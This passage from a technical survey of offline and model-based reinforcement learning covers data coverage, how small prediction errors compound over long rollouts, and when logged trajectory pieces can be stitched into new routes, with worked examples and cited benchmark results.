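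### When the state includes the whole history

The log of the two operators becomes Markov if the designer adds the previous action to the state. The log still never contains going left after having gone left, but that combination is now a single state-action pair, so C_step becomes infinite. A per-step test can now detect the gap, as a test on whole trajectories already could.

A designer could go further and put the entire history into the state, which guarantees that the state is Markov. But per-step coverage then becomes per-trajectory coverage and no longer reduces the data needed, as Jia and colleagues point out with the example of language models. A language model's state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it, so the last state contains the complete trajectory.

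The states in such a problem form a tree, with exactly one path to each state. In the left-right example with a full history, the occupancy of the target's state-action pair at step h is 1/2ʰ under the behaviour policy, so the ratio doubles at each step and reaches 2²⁰ at the end. If the only reward lies at the end of the all-left branch, a trajectory that turns right even once provides no information about that reward. It takes about 3.1 million logged trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing the reward at least once.

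In the original version, with one state per step, all paths run through the same states, so a trajectory that went right at step 3 is still good evidence about going left at step 4. The Markov case needs less data because different histories can share evidence in this way. Sharing is valid only if what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the trajectory reached it. A log that omits the battery charge breaks that condition. Including the whole history in the state doesn't help, because different histories then never meet in the same state and have no evidence to share.

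Most useful additions to the state require far less extra data than a full history would. Recording the battery charge might double the data needed at M, while recording the vehicle's full route since it left the factory would require more data than any log contains.

### Succeeding at every step

The results on totals rely on addition, but safety requirements often aren't additive. If a robot collides on one step out of 20, the whole trip is unsafe. Ren and Xie study what they call the all-success objective, where each step either succeeds or fails and the trajectory succeeds only if every step does. The outcome is a product of ones and zeros instead of a sum.

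They prove that when the log records only this final outcome, learning can require a number of trajectories that grows as 2ᴴ. The environment in their proof is deterministic and its per-step coefficient is at most 2, so coverage of single steps is excellent. With n trajectories, the expected shortfall in the probability of success is at least ¼ × (1 − n/2ᴴ⁻¹) for at least one problem in the family they consider. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 on every problem in the family takes more than 2ᴴ⁻² trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for 50.

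Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps, one of two actions is correct at each step, and the behaviour policy chooses at random. Only about one logged trajectory in a million opens the lock. The rest are all labelled "failed", whether they got one step wrong or all twenty. Two codes that differ only in the last digit disagree about the last action in every trajectory, but about the outcome of only two of the 2²⁰ possible action sequences. Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient that divides the disagreement about single steps by the disagreement about outcomes. For these two codes the ratio is 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Their positive result covers objectives for which this coefficient stays small, as does a similar one for the information lost when the algorithm works backwards from later steps to earlier ones.

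The exponential result depends on the steps being unlabeled. If the log marked each step as correct or wrong, 12 random trajectories would have a 99% chance of including both actions at every step, which is enough to work out the code. The learner could then open the lock without more data, even though none of the 12 trajectories is likely to contain the full plan.

So "no failure at any step" is a reasonable safety property to learn from logs, provided the logs record the step at which each failure happened. A fleet operator who stores only "trip completed" or "trip not completed" may be losing the most valuable information. The difference in data is just as large for checking a plan as for finding one. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that a plan fails less than 1% of the time needs about 300 runs of the whole plan without a failure. But if failures at different steps are independent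 and depend only on the recorded state and action, 300 failure-free trials of each step are equally good evidence, even if they come from different trips. In the left-right example, a log of about 700 trajectories would supply those trials for the all-left plan, while it would take about 315 million to get 300 complete all-left trajectories.

Step labels help less if a failure ends the trajectory. If the combination lock stops at the first wrong action, the log has data on step 20 only from trajectories that got the first 19 steps right, which is one in 524,288. Even with every step labelled, the late steps have almost no data, and C_step rises back to 2²⁰. Crashes, falls and emergency stops end trajectories this way. A simulator that can start mid-trajectory avoids the problem, as does a behaviour policy that rarely fails.

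Logs from competent operators are usually in that better position. If an operator completes each step with 99% probability, 61% of 50-step trips succeed. If failures are also deterministic, each successful trip shows that all its steps were safe, so the final label is nearly as good as 50 separate ones. The exponential bound applies to logs in which success is very rare.

All of this assumes that a failure depends only on the recorded state and action. In the battery example, failure also depends on the battery's charge. If the log omits the charge, 300 clean trials of each leg would make an engineer confident in a route that strands the vehicle.

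## How do small prediction errors carry a long rollout away from the data?

The coverage results above assume that the real environment produces the states along a plan. In a rollout, the model produces them, so an error at the first step affects every later step.

### The standard bound

Suppose the real system and the rollout start in the same state and receive the same actions. Let f be the true rule for the next state, f̂ the learned rule, and Eₖ the distance between the imagined state ŝₖ and the real state sₖ after k steps. The bound rests on two assumptions:

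- From any state and action, the model's next state is within e of the true one.
- If the same action is taken in two different states, the true next states are at most L times as far apart as the original states were.

To get from one step to the next, consider f(ŝₖ, aₖ), the state that the real system would reach if it started from the imagined state. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

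Eₖ₊₁ ≤ |f̂(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(ŝₖ, aₖ)| + |f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)| ≤ e + L × Eₖ

Each step adds a fresh error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L. This gives E₁ ≤ e, then E₂ ≤ e + Le, then E₃ ≤ e + Le + L²e, and after H steps

E_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the bound this way and credit Asadi, Misra and Littman's 2018 work on model-based reinforcement learning. For e = 0.01, it allows these errors:

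| Stretch per step, L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

A pendulum with friction has L below 1, because it comes to rest no matter where it started and old errors fade. A stick balanced on its end has L above 1, because a slight tilt soon becomes a large one. Li and colleagues expect values above 1 in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects. A more accurate model helps little in such systems. Halving e doubles how long a rollout stays within a given error if L is 1, but adds only about seven steps to a long rollout if L is 1.1.

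A single L can also hide where the growth comes from. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies states made up of items, such as software tools, and the links between them. An error about an item can cause an error about a link, and vice versa. Suppose each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 of its size per step on its own, but also adds 0.2 of its size to the other. By the paper's formula, the combined error can then grow by a factor of 1.1 per step.

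Real errors can be far below the bound. Song and Cai estimated the stretch factor for seven kinds of network with 50 items each. For the network in which every item is linked to every other, they estimated about 225, which would allow a one-step error to grow by a factor of roughly 10⁷³ in 32 steps. Yet the measured error for that network at 32 steps was the smallest of the seven and was not growing. One likely reason is that L describes the worst case over all states and directions, which a rollout may never encounter. But some of their rollouts did diverge, on three of the seven kinds of network, so low typical errors don't guarantee that every rollout will stay accurate.

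### The error has to be small where the rollout goes

The derivation requires the model to be accurate at the imagined state ŝₖ, but training measures its accuracy at logged states. Once a rollout has drifted a little, the model is predicting from states that may not be in its training data, where its one-step error may be larger.

This feedback makes the error bound grow faster. Suppose the one-step error is e on the real trajectory and rises to e + c × Eₖ at distance Eₖ from it. Then the recursion becomes Eₖ₊₁ ≤ e + (L + c) × Eₖ. With e = 0.01, L = 1 and c = 0.1, the bound after 50 steps is 11.6, compared with 0.5 when c = 0, although the model's score on logged states is the same in both cases.

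Deriving the bound through f̂(sₖ, aₖ), the model's prediction from the real state, avoids the assumption about imagined states. The result is Eₖ₊₁ ≤ e + L̂ × Eₖ, where L̂ is the factor by which the model stretches differences between states. The one-step error bound e then only has to hold at the states the real system visits. This is no easier to check for a new plan, because the planner has access only to the imagined states, and the real ones may lie outside the log.

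Researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, met the same problem earlier. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its extra loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². One error can take the policy to states the expert never visited, where it may keep making errors until the end. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the chance of having gone wrong by step t is at most 0.01t. Summed over the 50 steps, this gives up to 12.75 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.5 if the policy recovered from each error at once.

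Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's 2011 remedy was to let the policy act and then ask the expert what to do in the states the policy had reached. A planner with a fixed log can't do anything equivalent, because the log has no record of what would have happened from a state that existed only in the model.

Long sequences also go wrong for reasons other than compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines how many actions an imitation-learned robot policy should carry out before it observes the scene again. Measures against compounding error changed the best number only modestly, and changing whether the expert acted on the current state alone or also on earlier history had a larger effect. Compounding error mattered most with only 100 demonstrations, when even a policy trained on an expert who used only the current state did best by executing four actions at a time.

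### Leaving the data, or leaving reality

A rollout can go wrong in two ways. Its predicted states may drift away from the states in the log, as when a simulated robot arm bends into a pose no real arm has taken. Or the predicted states may stay similar to logged ones while the real system, given the same actions, reaches different states.

Suppose a delivery robot's logs contain hundreds of trips through a doorway with 5 cm of clearance on each side. The model gets the robot's heading wrong by one degree over the 5 metres before the door. In the predicted rollout, the robot passes through the middle of the doorway and continues down the corridor, but the real robot arrives about 9 cm to the side, hits the frame and stops. By the end of the plan, the predicted and real positions are many metres apart, even though every predicted state looks like a state from the logged trips.

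A support test on imagined states can catch the bent arm but not the missed doorway. Testing the actions and transitions too would not necessarily help, because each predicted movement differs from the true one by less than any reasonable tolerance. In the bound, a per-step support test helps keep e small at the states the rollout visits, but it does not limit L. If e is 0.01 and L is 1.1, a 50-step plan can pass at every step and the real system could still end up 11.6 units from the predicted state.

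*DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model to guess which situations will make a trained agent fail, then checks the guesses in a simulator. On DonkeyCar, a driving task, the imagined car could keep driving after the real one had crashed. The guesses were still useful because this error pushed failure scores towards zero but could leave their order intact. The lengths of imagined and real episodes had a rank correlation of 0.82. Such a ranking helps a tester decide what to simulate first, but it isn't enough for someone who needs to know whether the plan they are about to execute will crash.

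DreamerV3's walking figure on a slippery floor is another example, but there the error was present from the start because the model lacked information about the friction. In the doorway example, the error accumulates from small inaccuracies. The imagined states look normal in both cases, and the only direct evidence of trouble comes from running the plan.

### How fast do errors grow in practice?

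Li and colleagues measured this on four simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a walking humanoid, a hopper and a running walker. One of the models they tested, MoSim, includes equations for the motion of rigid bodies and predicts one step at a time. They ran it on random actions and on a trained expert's actions with short random stretches mixed in. In each case, they had trained it on the same kind of data. The table gives its mean squared error at the last step of each rollout.

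| Body and actions | 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, random | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Cheetah, expert | 0.28 | 1.82 | 11.0 | unstable |
| Humanoid, random | 0.34 | 3.06 | 4.52 | 5.25 |
| Humanoid, expert | 0.69 | 9.25 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Hopper, random | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 0.56 | 30.3 | unstable |
| Walker, random | 0.07 | 1.77 | 15.4 | unstable |
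| Walker, expert | 0.35 | 11.9 | 33.8 | unstable |

"Unstable" means that the rollout broke down numerically and gave no finite answer.

The table reports squared errors, so a hundredfold rise in the table is a tenfold rise in distance. For the cheetah under expert actions, the distance grew about sixfold between 1 and 100 steps, well below the hundredfold growth that the bound allows at L = 1. The same rollouts still became unstable before step 200, so slow error growth over the first 100 steps does not guarantee stability afterward.

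Error growth depended heavily on the actions. Under random actions, the prediction error for the cheetah hardly changed between 100 and 200 steps. Random actions probably leave it shuffling in place, while expert actions make it run, with fast contacts that magnify small differences. If so, an engineer who measures rollout error on gentle logged behaviour will learn little about the error to expect on a more ambitious plan.

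*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same team, gave four types of model 10 real steps and had them predict the next 90. On a freely rotating object, MoSim's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.001 to 0.08 for the others. On the video game Pong, MoSim had the largest error of the four, at 2,684, compared with 333 for the best model. In longer rollouts, MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed less.

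A flat error curve can be a bad sign, though. *SmallWorlds* suggests that the other models gradually lose track of the particular trajectory and fall back on their general knowledge of how the system behaves. Their error stops growing because they have little information about that trajectory left to lose. As in the doorway problem, the predicted states are typical but no longer right. For a spinning top, the error fell over time, as it should in a system with L below 1, probably because the real top comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

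None of these figures separates the error added by recursion from the error due to the difficulty of the states themselves. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for a small four-rotor drone, dividing each model's rollout error by its error when given the real preceding states instead of its own predictions. For a baseline that predicts the drone's state directly, this ratio passed 1 after about 12 steps and reached 2.4 after 60 steps, or three seconds of flight. More than half of the baseline's error at that point therefore came from using its own predictions as input. For the paper's own model, which predicts in a compressed internal representation, the ratio reached only 1.4.

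### Short rollouts

The simplest remedy is to stop early. With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error is at most 0.06 after five steps and at most 11.6 after 50. Janner and three colleagues made short rollouts practical in 2019 by starting many of them from states throughout the log, so that a policy could still train on situations that occur late in a task. *World Models* describes their analysis as showing that the gap between predicted and real returns grows linearly with the rollout length and the one-step error.

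Starting from the middle of the log is useful for training a policy. A planner has to start from where the system is now, so a five-step rollout shows it only the next five steps. It needs some other estimate of what follows, usually a learned value function, which predicts the total future reward from a state. The planner's score is then

predicted rewards for H steps + γᴴ × estimated value of the state reached

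where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that the value function has errors of its own and tends to overrate unfamiliar actions. With γ = 0.99, a value estimate that is 10 points too high adds 9.5 points to the score of a 5-step rollout, but only 1.3 points after 200 steps. Short rollouts therefore exchange errors about states for errors about value.

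They tested this trade-off by training policies on rollouts that often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the policies performed about as well as leading methods that penalize unfamiliar actions, while versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated values. The method limits its long rollouts by training several models and cutting a rollout off where they disagree too much, much as Kim and Sreenath cut theirs off with a support score. It also removes the usual penalties on unfamiliar actions, which would hold the value estimates down, so the result doesn't show that every method should use longer rollouts.

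A short rollout may also end before anything informative happens. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot receives a reward only if it completes its task. Longer imagined rollouts produced better policies within the range tested, possibly because the robot completed its task in more of them.

If the system can observe its surroundings during execution, it can replan after each action. Each new rollout then starts from a measured state, and the error drops back to roughly the size of the measurement error. Rao and colleagues' drone plans only 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, and replans continually. Replanning would save the delivery robot if it measured its heading before reaching the door. Replanning doesn't help when the consequences of a choice appear only after it is too late to reverse it, such as setting off on a road that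 uses too much battery.

### Predicting several steps at once

A model can also skip the intermediate predictions, as in the multi-step model that Asadi and colleagues proposed in 2019. Li and colleagues' version takes the starting state and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the final state in one pass. It never takes its own predictions as input, so its only error is on that one long prediction. They write this error as δ_K for K steps.

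They acknowledge that this "relocates" the difficulty instead of removing it, because the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. The gain depends on whether δ_K is smaller than the error of a K-step rollout. Suppose five direct predictions of 10 steps each cover 50 steps, and L is 1.1. If each direct prediction is only as good as the 10-step rollout bound, 0.16, the final bound is still 11.6. If training reduces the 10-step error to 0.05, the final bound falls to 3.7. The environment's dynamics still multiply an error from the first block by 1.1 at every later step.

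Their comparison on the humanoid includes a recurrent model, which processes the actions one after another. They trained it once on predictions of up to 3 steps, as its inventors had, and once on predictions of up to 100. All three models in the table learned from expert data. The errors are on a normalized scale.

| Model | Test actions | 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
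| Recurrent, trained to 3 steps | expert | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Recurrent, trained to 100 steps | expert | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Direct, trained to 100 steps | expert | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent, trained to 3 steps | random | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, trained to 100 steps | random | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Direct, trained to 100 steps | random | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

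Most of the improvement comes from training on long predictions, since the recurrent model gains nearly as much as the direct one. Ordinary one-step training weights every transition equally. But with L = 1.1, an error at the first of 50 steps affects the final state 107 times as much as an equal error at the last, and training on the final state accounts for this difference. The drawback is less accurate one-step prediction. In the one-step column, the direct model's error is about twice that of the model trained on short predictions.

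The random-action rows matter most for planning. When the test switches from expert to random actions, the direct model's error at 100 steps rises from 0.27 to 0.61, while the short-trained model's error, which was already large, barely changes. A one-step model can reuse what it learned about each action in any order, but a direct model takes the whole sequence as a single input, and most long sequences are absent from its training data. Direct prediction can therefore bring back the need for whole-trajectory support that a one-step model avoids. The direct model still had the lower error here, so it generalized to some extent, but random actions are a milder test than sequences a planner has chosen for their high scores.

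Direct predictions also give little information about the route. Li and colleagues obtain intermediate states by running the model on successively longer parts of the action sequence, and their predicted 70-step game of Pong stays visually close to the real one. But consecutive predictions aren't guaranteed to fit together. One might place the delivery robot on the near side of a wall and the next on the far side, with no possible transition between them. A support test would have to check those transitions as well as the states. The study measured only prediction error, so we don't know from it whether plans made with the direct model work better.

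*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a model that predicts all the states in a block of future steps in one call. This keeps the intermediate states without feeding any of them back into the model. The policy also proposes a block of actions, but the robot executes only the first before taking a new observation. Diffusion planners go further and generate all the steps of a trajectory together.

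No form of multi-step prediction removes uncertainty about the starting state. If the sensors are off by 0.01 and L is 1.1, the real system may be 1.17 away from the prediction after 50 steps, even with a perfect model. When the model's input doesn't determine which side of the doorframe the robot will reach, training on squared error also favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which may place the robot halfway into the wall.

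### Training on the model's own outputs

The third remedy keeps the one-step model but changes its training. The designer rolls the model forward along a logged action sequence and penalizes the distance between its predictions and the logged states. This trains the model on the kind of slightly wrong inputs it will receive in use. Talvitie developed this idea in 2017 under the name "self-correcting models".

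Training a model on its own rollouts addresses both kinds of departure, as long as the actions come from the log. A rollout that stays among familiar states but follows the wrong trajectory scores badly, because it is compared with what really happened. Rao and colleagues trained their drone model on its own 20-step rollouts, and its error ratio remained low at 60 steps. They credit its internal representation, but the training on rollouts may account for part of the difference. Song and Cai use a similar penalty, a second penalty that limits how much the network can amplify differences between inputs, and extra weight on important items. Together, these prevented the divergence they had seen. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* replayed 100-step action sequences from robot tasks. One model began to drift badly at about step 50 in several of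 them, while one trained recursively did better, though this comparison is visual and has no error figures.

Training a model to correct its own errors can distort its one-step predictions. Suppose the model places the robot 9 cm too far left, and the log shows that the real robot next moved forward 10 cm. Training then teaches the model to move the imagined robot 10 cm forward and 9 cm right, to match the real robot's position, even though no real robot would jump sideways. This correction helps if the model always drifts left in that situation, but it produces a wrong prediction when a robot really is 9 cm to the left.

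Long training rollouts also take a lot of memory and computation, because the computer has to store every intermediate step and trace the final error back through all of them. As Li and colleagues note, the training signal can fade or explode along the way, which is one reason designers usually train on far fewer steps than they later plan over.

Noise in the starting state also limits how accurate a rollout can be. Rao and colleagues' model had a median error about 55% lower than the baseline's without added sensor noise, but only about 10% lower at the highest noise level they tried. Better training reduces the errors a model adds during a rollout, but has less effect on errors already present in the starting state.

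For a planner, the most serious restriction is that the log contains true outcomes only for the actions that were recorded. Training on rollouts teaches the model to recover from its own errors along those sequences, but a search through thousands of other sequences can still find one that leads to errors the model was never trained to correct.

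## When can familiar pieces be joined into a new trajectory?

Offline reinforcement learning has to learn from a fixed log without further trials, and the best route may appear in that log only in pieces. It would therefore lose much of its value if a designer allowed only sequences already in the log. Suppose one driver reached a depot in 10 minutes and took 30 more to reach the customer, while a second driver took 30 minutes to reach the same depot and 10 more to reach the customer. Both trips lasted 40 minutes, but joining their fast halves gives a 20-minute trip that nobody has driven. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If ten logged trips all pass through the same three depots, each has four legs, and choosing every leg freely gives 10⁴, or 10,000, routes.

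Joining pieces also helps when every logged trajectory is already optimal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) calls this goal stitching. In its example, each logged trajectory shows a robot moving one object, and joining two of them lets the robot move two objects in a row.

### Joining by value backup

Many offline methods join pieces through a learned value function Q(s, a), which depends on the action as well as the state. A value backup updates this estimate from the estimates for the next state:

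Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Suppose the logged journeys are A to M to C and B to M to D, the reward is 1 for arriving at D and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The leg from M to D gives "head for D" a value of 1 at M. The leg from A to M has no reward, but it ends at M, where the best value is now 1, so "head for M" gets a value of 0.9 at A. The backup therefore produces a route from A to D, even though no logged journey contains both legs.

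Researchers call methods that learn this way temporal-difference methods. A Monte Carlo method learns instead from the total reward that followed each logged action. The only journey from A ended at C and earned nothing, so the Monte Carlo value of "head for M" at A is 0.

Joining the pieces at M is valid only if M is a Markov state. It isn't one if the log omits the battery charge. The backup should also consider only actions that the log supports at s′, because taking the largest value favours actions whose values are overestimated. The route from A through M to D passes this per-step support test. A test for whole-trajectory support could reject the routes that backups are meant to find.

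When states are continuous, trajectories rarely meet. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path hardly ever does. A neural network can still pass value from one trajectory to another, because it gives similar states similar values. The two trajectories are then joined across a gap, and nobody has stated or tested how large that gap is allowed to be.

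Backups through a network can also fail if the network can't represent the new target function that each backup produces. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) construct environments in which a policy network of fixed size can represent the best policy, but a two-layer value network has to grow in proportion to the number of states to represent these targets.

### Building the joins explicitly

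Char, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *BATS*, make each join a visible link in a graph. The logged states are the nodes and the logged transitions are the edges. This graph alone offers almost no choices, because few states recur. The algorithm therefore looks for short links between logged trajectories, using the cross-entropy method to find actions that carry a learned dynamics model from one state s to another state s′. It accepts a link only under these conditions:

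- The graph already has a path from s to s′ with at most K edges, plus exactly one hop between two states within a small distance ε of each other. If a neighbour of s can reach s′, then s probably can too.
- The link uses as many actions as that path has edges.
- In the model, the last action ends within a tolerance δ of s′.
- The destination s′ is a logged state, never an imagined one from an earlier link.
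- The link's reward includes a penalty that grows with the remaining gap.

To save computation, the algorithm tries a link only if s′ has a higher value than the state its current policy would reach in the same number of steps. Since the graph is finite, the algorithm can compute the best route exactly. A neural network then learns to copy the best routes, so that it can also act in states outside the graph.

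If each penalty is at least as large as the most the gap can change future reward, then subtracting the penalties from the graph's value gives a lower bound on the policy's real value, and adding them gives an upper bound. Char and colleagues prove this for one-action links in a deterministic environment, assuming that the final network copies the graph's actions perfectly. The proof also requires a distance between states that reflects differences in value, and a designer has to learn that distance from data.

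The researchers first tried the method on mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The log held mostly random actions and five expert trajectories. Copying the log failed, but copying the joined trajectories scored about 95 points, where 90 counts as solving the task. When the researchers replayed the actions of one joined trajectory, the car's actual path stayed close to it, whereas the learned model's prediction from the same actions was badly wrong before step 100. The joined trajectory used the learned model only for its short links, so the model's errors had little time to compound.

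The main test used mazes from D4RL, an older collection of offline datasets. The data came from a controller that wandered through each maze at random, and the new policy had to reach a particular spot and stay there. The scores are total rewards.

| Maze | Copying the log | Best of four offline methods without a model | COMBO (short model rollouts) | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.8 | 88.2 | 76.2 | 141.8 |
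| Medium | 30.3 | 33.8 | 74.8 | 133.6 |
| Large | 5.0 | 40.6 | 150.3 | 107.7 |

These scores don't isolate the benefit of joining. BATS copied only the trajectories relevant to the task, while several of the other policies reached the goal and then left it, as the wandering controller had done. The value bounds don't apply to the mazes, because Char and colleagues couldn't get their learned distance to work outside mountain car and used ordinary distance instead. They also report that joining is hard when states have many dimensions.

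### The case against imitation

A simpler family of methods labels each logged action with a goal that the trajectory later reached, then trains a network to output the action given the state and the goal, without backups or a graph. From the journey A, M, C, such a network learns to head for M from A when the goal is M or C, but it has no example of what to do at A when the goal is D.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, therefore define stitching as a form of generalisation in which the learner has to handle a state and a goal that each occur in the log but never in the same trajectory. They prove that if several policies produced the log, some of these pairs can stay absent however many trajectories each policy adds. As with the two operators who always alternated left and right, a single Markov policy could visit every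 state as often as the original policies did together and still connect states and goals that they never connected.

To test this, Ghugare and colleagues first checked the D4RL mazes and found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the training data. They then built new datasets in which each policy that collected data stayed in its own region of a maze, and they drew the test start and goal from different regions. Two imitation methods performed poorly on these tests, RvS (a plain network) and Decision Transformer (which also takes in the history). Ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and extra layers didn't help at all.

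Changing the training examples worked better. For a logged action and its goal, Ghugare and colleagues found another trajectory that passed near that goal and replaced the goal with a later state from the second trajectory. In the journey example, "head for M" with goal M becomes "head for M" with goal D. With this change, RvS reached more goals on five of six maze tasks. Because the training data now contains the join, the join is only as reliable as the measure of "near", which here was straight-line distance between states.

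Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for networks that receive a desired total reward instead of a goal. Even if the log contains every action in every state of a deterministic environment, a network that sees only the current state and the desired reward will, on some problems, fall at least half a point short of the best total, where each step earns between 0 and 1. This happens because two environments with different rewards can produce identical training examples. They propose learning a dynamics model and a copy of the behaviour policy, generating new trajectories with both, and imitating the best ones. The pieces are then joined within these rollouts, which rely on the Markov property and accumulate error. Diffusion models can also join pieces.

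### Boxes on a grid

The proofs about imitation show that it isn't guaranteed to join pieces, but a network might do so anyway. Bortkiewicz and colleagues examined this with learned value functions, on a task simple enough that they could tell exactly which states an agent had seen.

Stitching can be exact or generalised. In exact stitching, the training data contain one trajectory from a state s to a waypoint w and another from w to the goal g, but none from s to g. In generalised stitching, the trajectories share no such waypoint. One leads from s to w′, and another leads to g from a different state, w″.

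A task is closed if the agent can solve it while staying on states from its training, and open if solutions, especially efficient ones, tend to leave those states. In an open task, the agent may fail because a state is unfamiliar, and such a failure is little evidence about whether it can join pieces.

Their agent rearranges boxes on a square grid using six actions: four moves, lift and drop. It can't get stuck, because there are no walls and it carries boxes instead of pushing them. Its goal is an arrangement of all the boxes. Eight boxes on a 5×5 grid can form more than a million arrangements.

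The study compared three kinds of algorithm. Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn by value backup. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) is a Monte Carlo method that learns to distinguish states that followed an action from other states. C-learning trains a classifier to estimate whether an action leads to the goal. The researchers also built a Monte Carlo version of DQN and a backup version of C-learning. Each agent trained for 5 million updates on 500 million transitions that it collected itself, so the results concern learning by trial and error and apply to fixed logs only by analogy.

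The Quarters task tests exact stitching. In training, the boxes start in one quarter of a 6×6 board and the agent learns to move them to an adjacent quarter. In testing, the agent must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by combining two familiar transfers, with a quarter in between as the waypoint. With one box, DQN was almost perfect on the diagonal task, while CRL and Monte Carlo C-learning had large gaps between training and test performance. DQN got worse as the researchers added boxes, and with four its success rate on the diagonal task was 0%.

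The Few-to-Many task tests generalised stitching on a 5×5 board. During training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent has to place the rest, while in the test it has to place all of them. Once it has placed enough boxes, the rest of the task is familiar from training, but the first part is new. The task is closed because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, so every arrangement of boxes is a possible training state.

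Monte Carlo methods did much better here. CRL still performed well when it had to move three boxes in training and four in the test. In a comparison with two boxes in training and three in the test, every method except Monte Carlo DQN had a fairly small gap between training and test performance, and the backup versions of DQN had almost none. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute Monte Carlo DQN's larger gap to poor exploration, and think the other Monte Carlo methods join pieces through the similarity of their internal representations.

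Larger value networks narrowed the gap for both kinds of method, and network size made more difference than the choice between backups and Monte Carlo learning. Ghugare and colleagues had found no benefit from extra layers, but they trained networks to imitate actions from a fixed log, whereas the agents on the grid learned values from data they could keep collecting. The size comparison covered only the closed task, so it isn't evidence that a larger network would let DQN succeed with four boxes.

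### Moving one box too early

To stay on familiar states in the diagonal transfer, the agent has to gather all the boxes in an adjacent quarter before taking any of them on to the goal. The transfer fails when the agent carries one box ahead while the others are still behind, which puts boxes in two diagonally opposite quarters at once. The agent has often seen a box in each of these places, but it never saw that combination in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw more failures of this kind as the number of boxes grew.

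Counting shows why extra boxes matter so much. Suppose every training state has all its boxes within two adjacent quarters:

| Boxes | Arrangements on the 6×6 board | Within two adjacent quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 468 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,928 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 11,736 | 20% |

With one box, the agent can't encounter an unfamiliar arrangement, but with four, training covers only a fifth of the arrangements. Exploration would have added some others, but lack of data wasn't the main obstacle. The four-box board has about 2.4 million states, counting the agent's position and whether it is carrying a box, so 500 million transitions could have visited each state about 200 times. Instead, training concentrated them on only some of the states. Rewarding speed probably makes this worse, because carrying a box straight to the far corner is faster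 than putting it down and picking it up again on the way.

Lifting a box on the real board works the same way in the new arrangement, wherever the distant boxes are. The error is in the learned value function, which takes the whole board as input and was never trained on such a board. A support test that checked each box separately would accept the state, while one that checked the whole arrangement would flag it. The separate test is good enough for predicting what the next action does, but not for deciding whether to trust this value function. If the boxes were heavy and stood on a shelf with a weight limit, the separate test would fail for prediction too. A designer can check parts of a state separately only if they interact neither in the environment nor in the learned function that the planner relies on.

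### Mazes whose solutions exist only in pieces

Results on D4RL are weak evidence about stitching, since a method can do well on its mazes by following state-goal pairs it has already seen. Park and colleagues classify D4RL's AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, as a benchmark that doesn't test goal stitching. *QHyer* (2026) shows sample routes through one D4RL maze, in which Decision Transformer wanders off while IQL, a method based on value backups, reaches the goal. That fits the theory, but it is a single visual comparison.

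OGBench includes datasets designed to test whether short trajectories can be joined into longer ones. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark's "navigate" datasets as containing long journeys by a noisy expert. The "stitch" datasets contain only short local journeys, and *MSPR* (2026) reports that none of these reaches a test goal by itself. In the giant ant maze they are 200 steps long, according to *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the longest task takes about 1,000 steps, so a solution needs at least five pieces.

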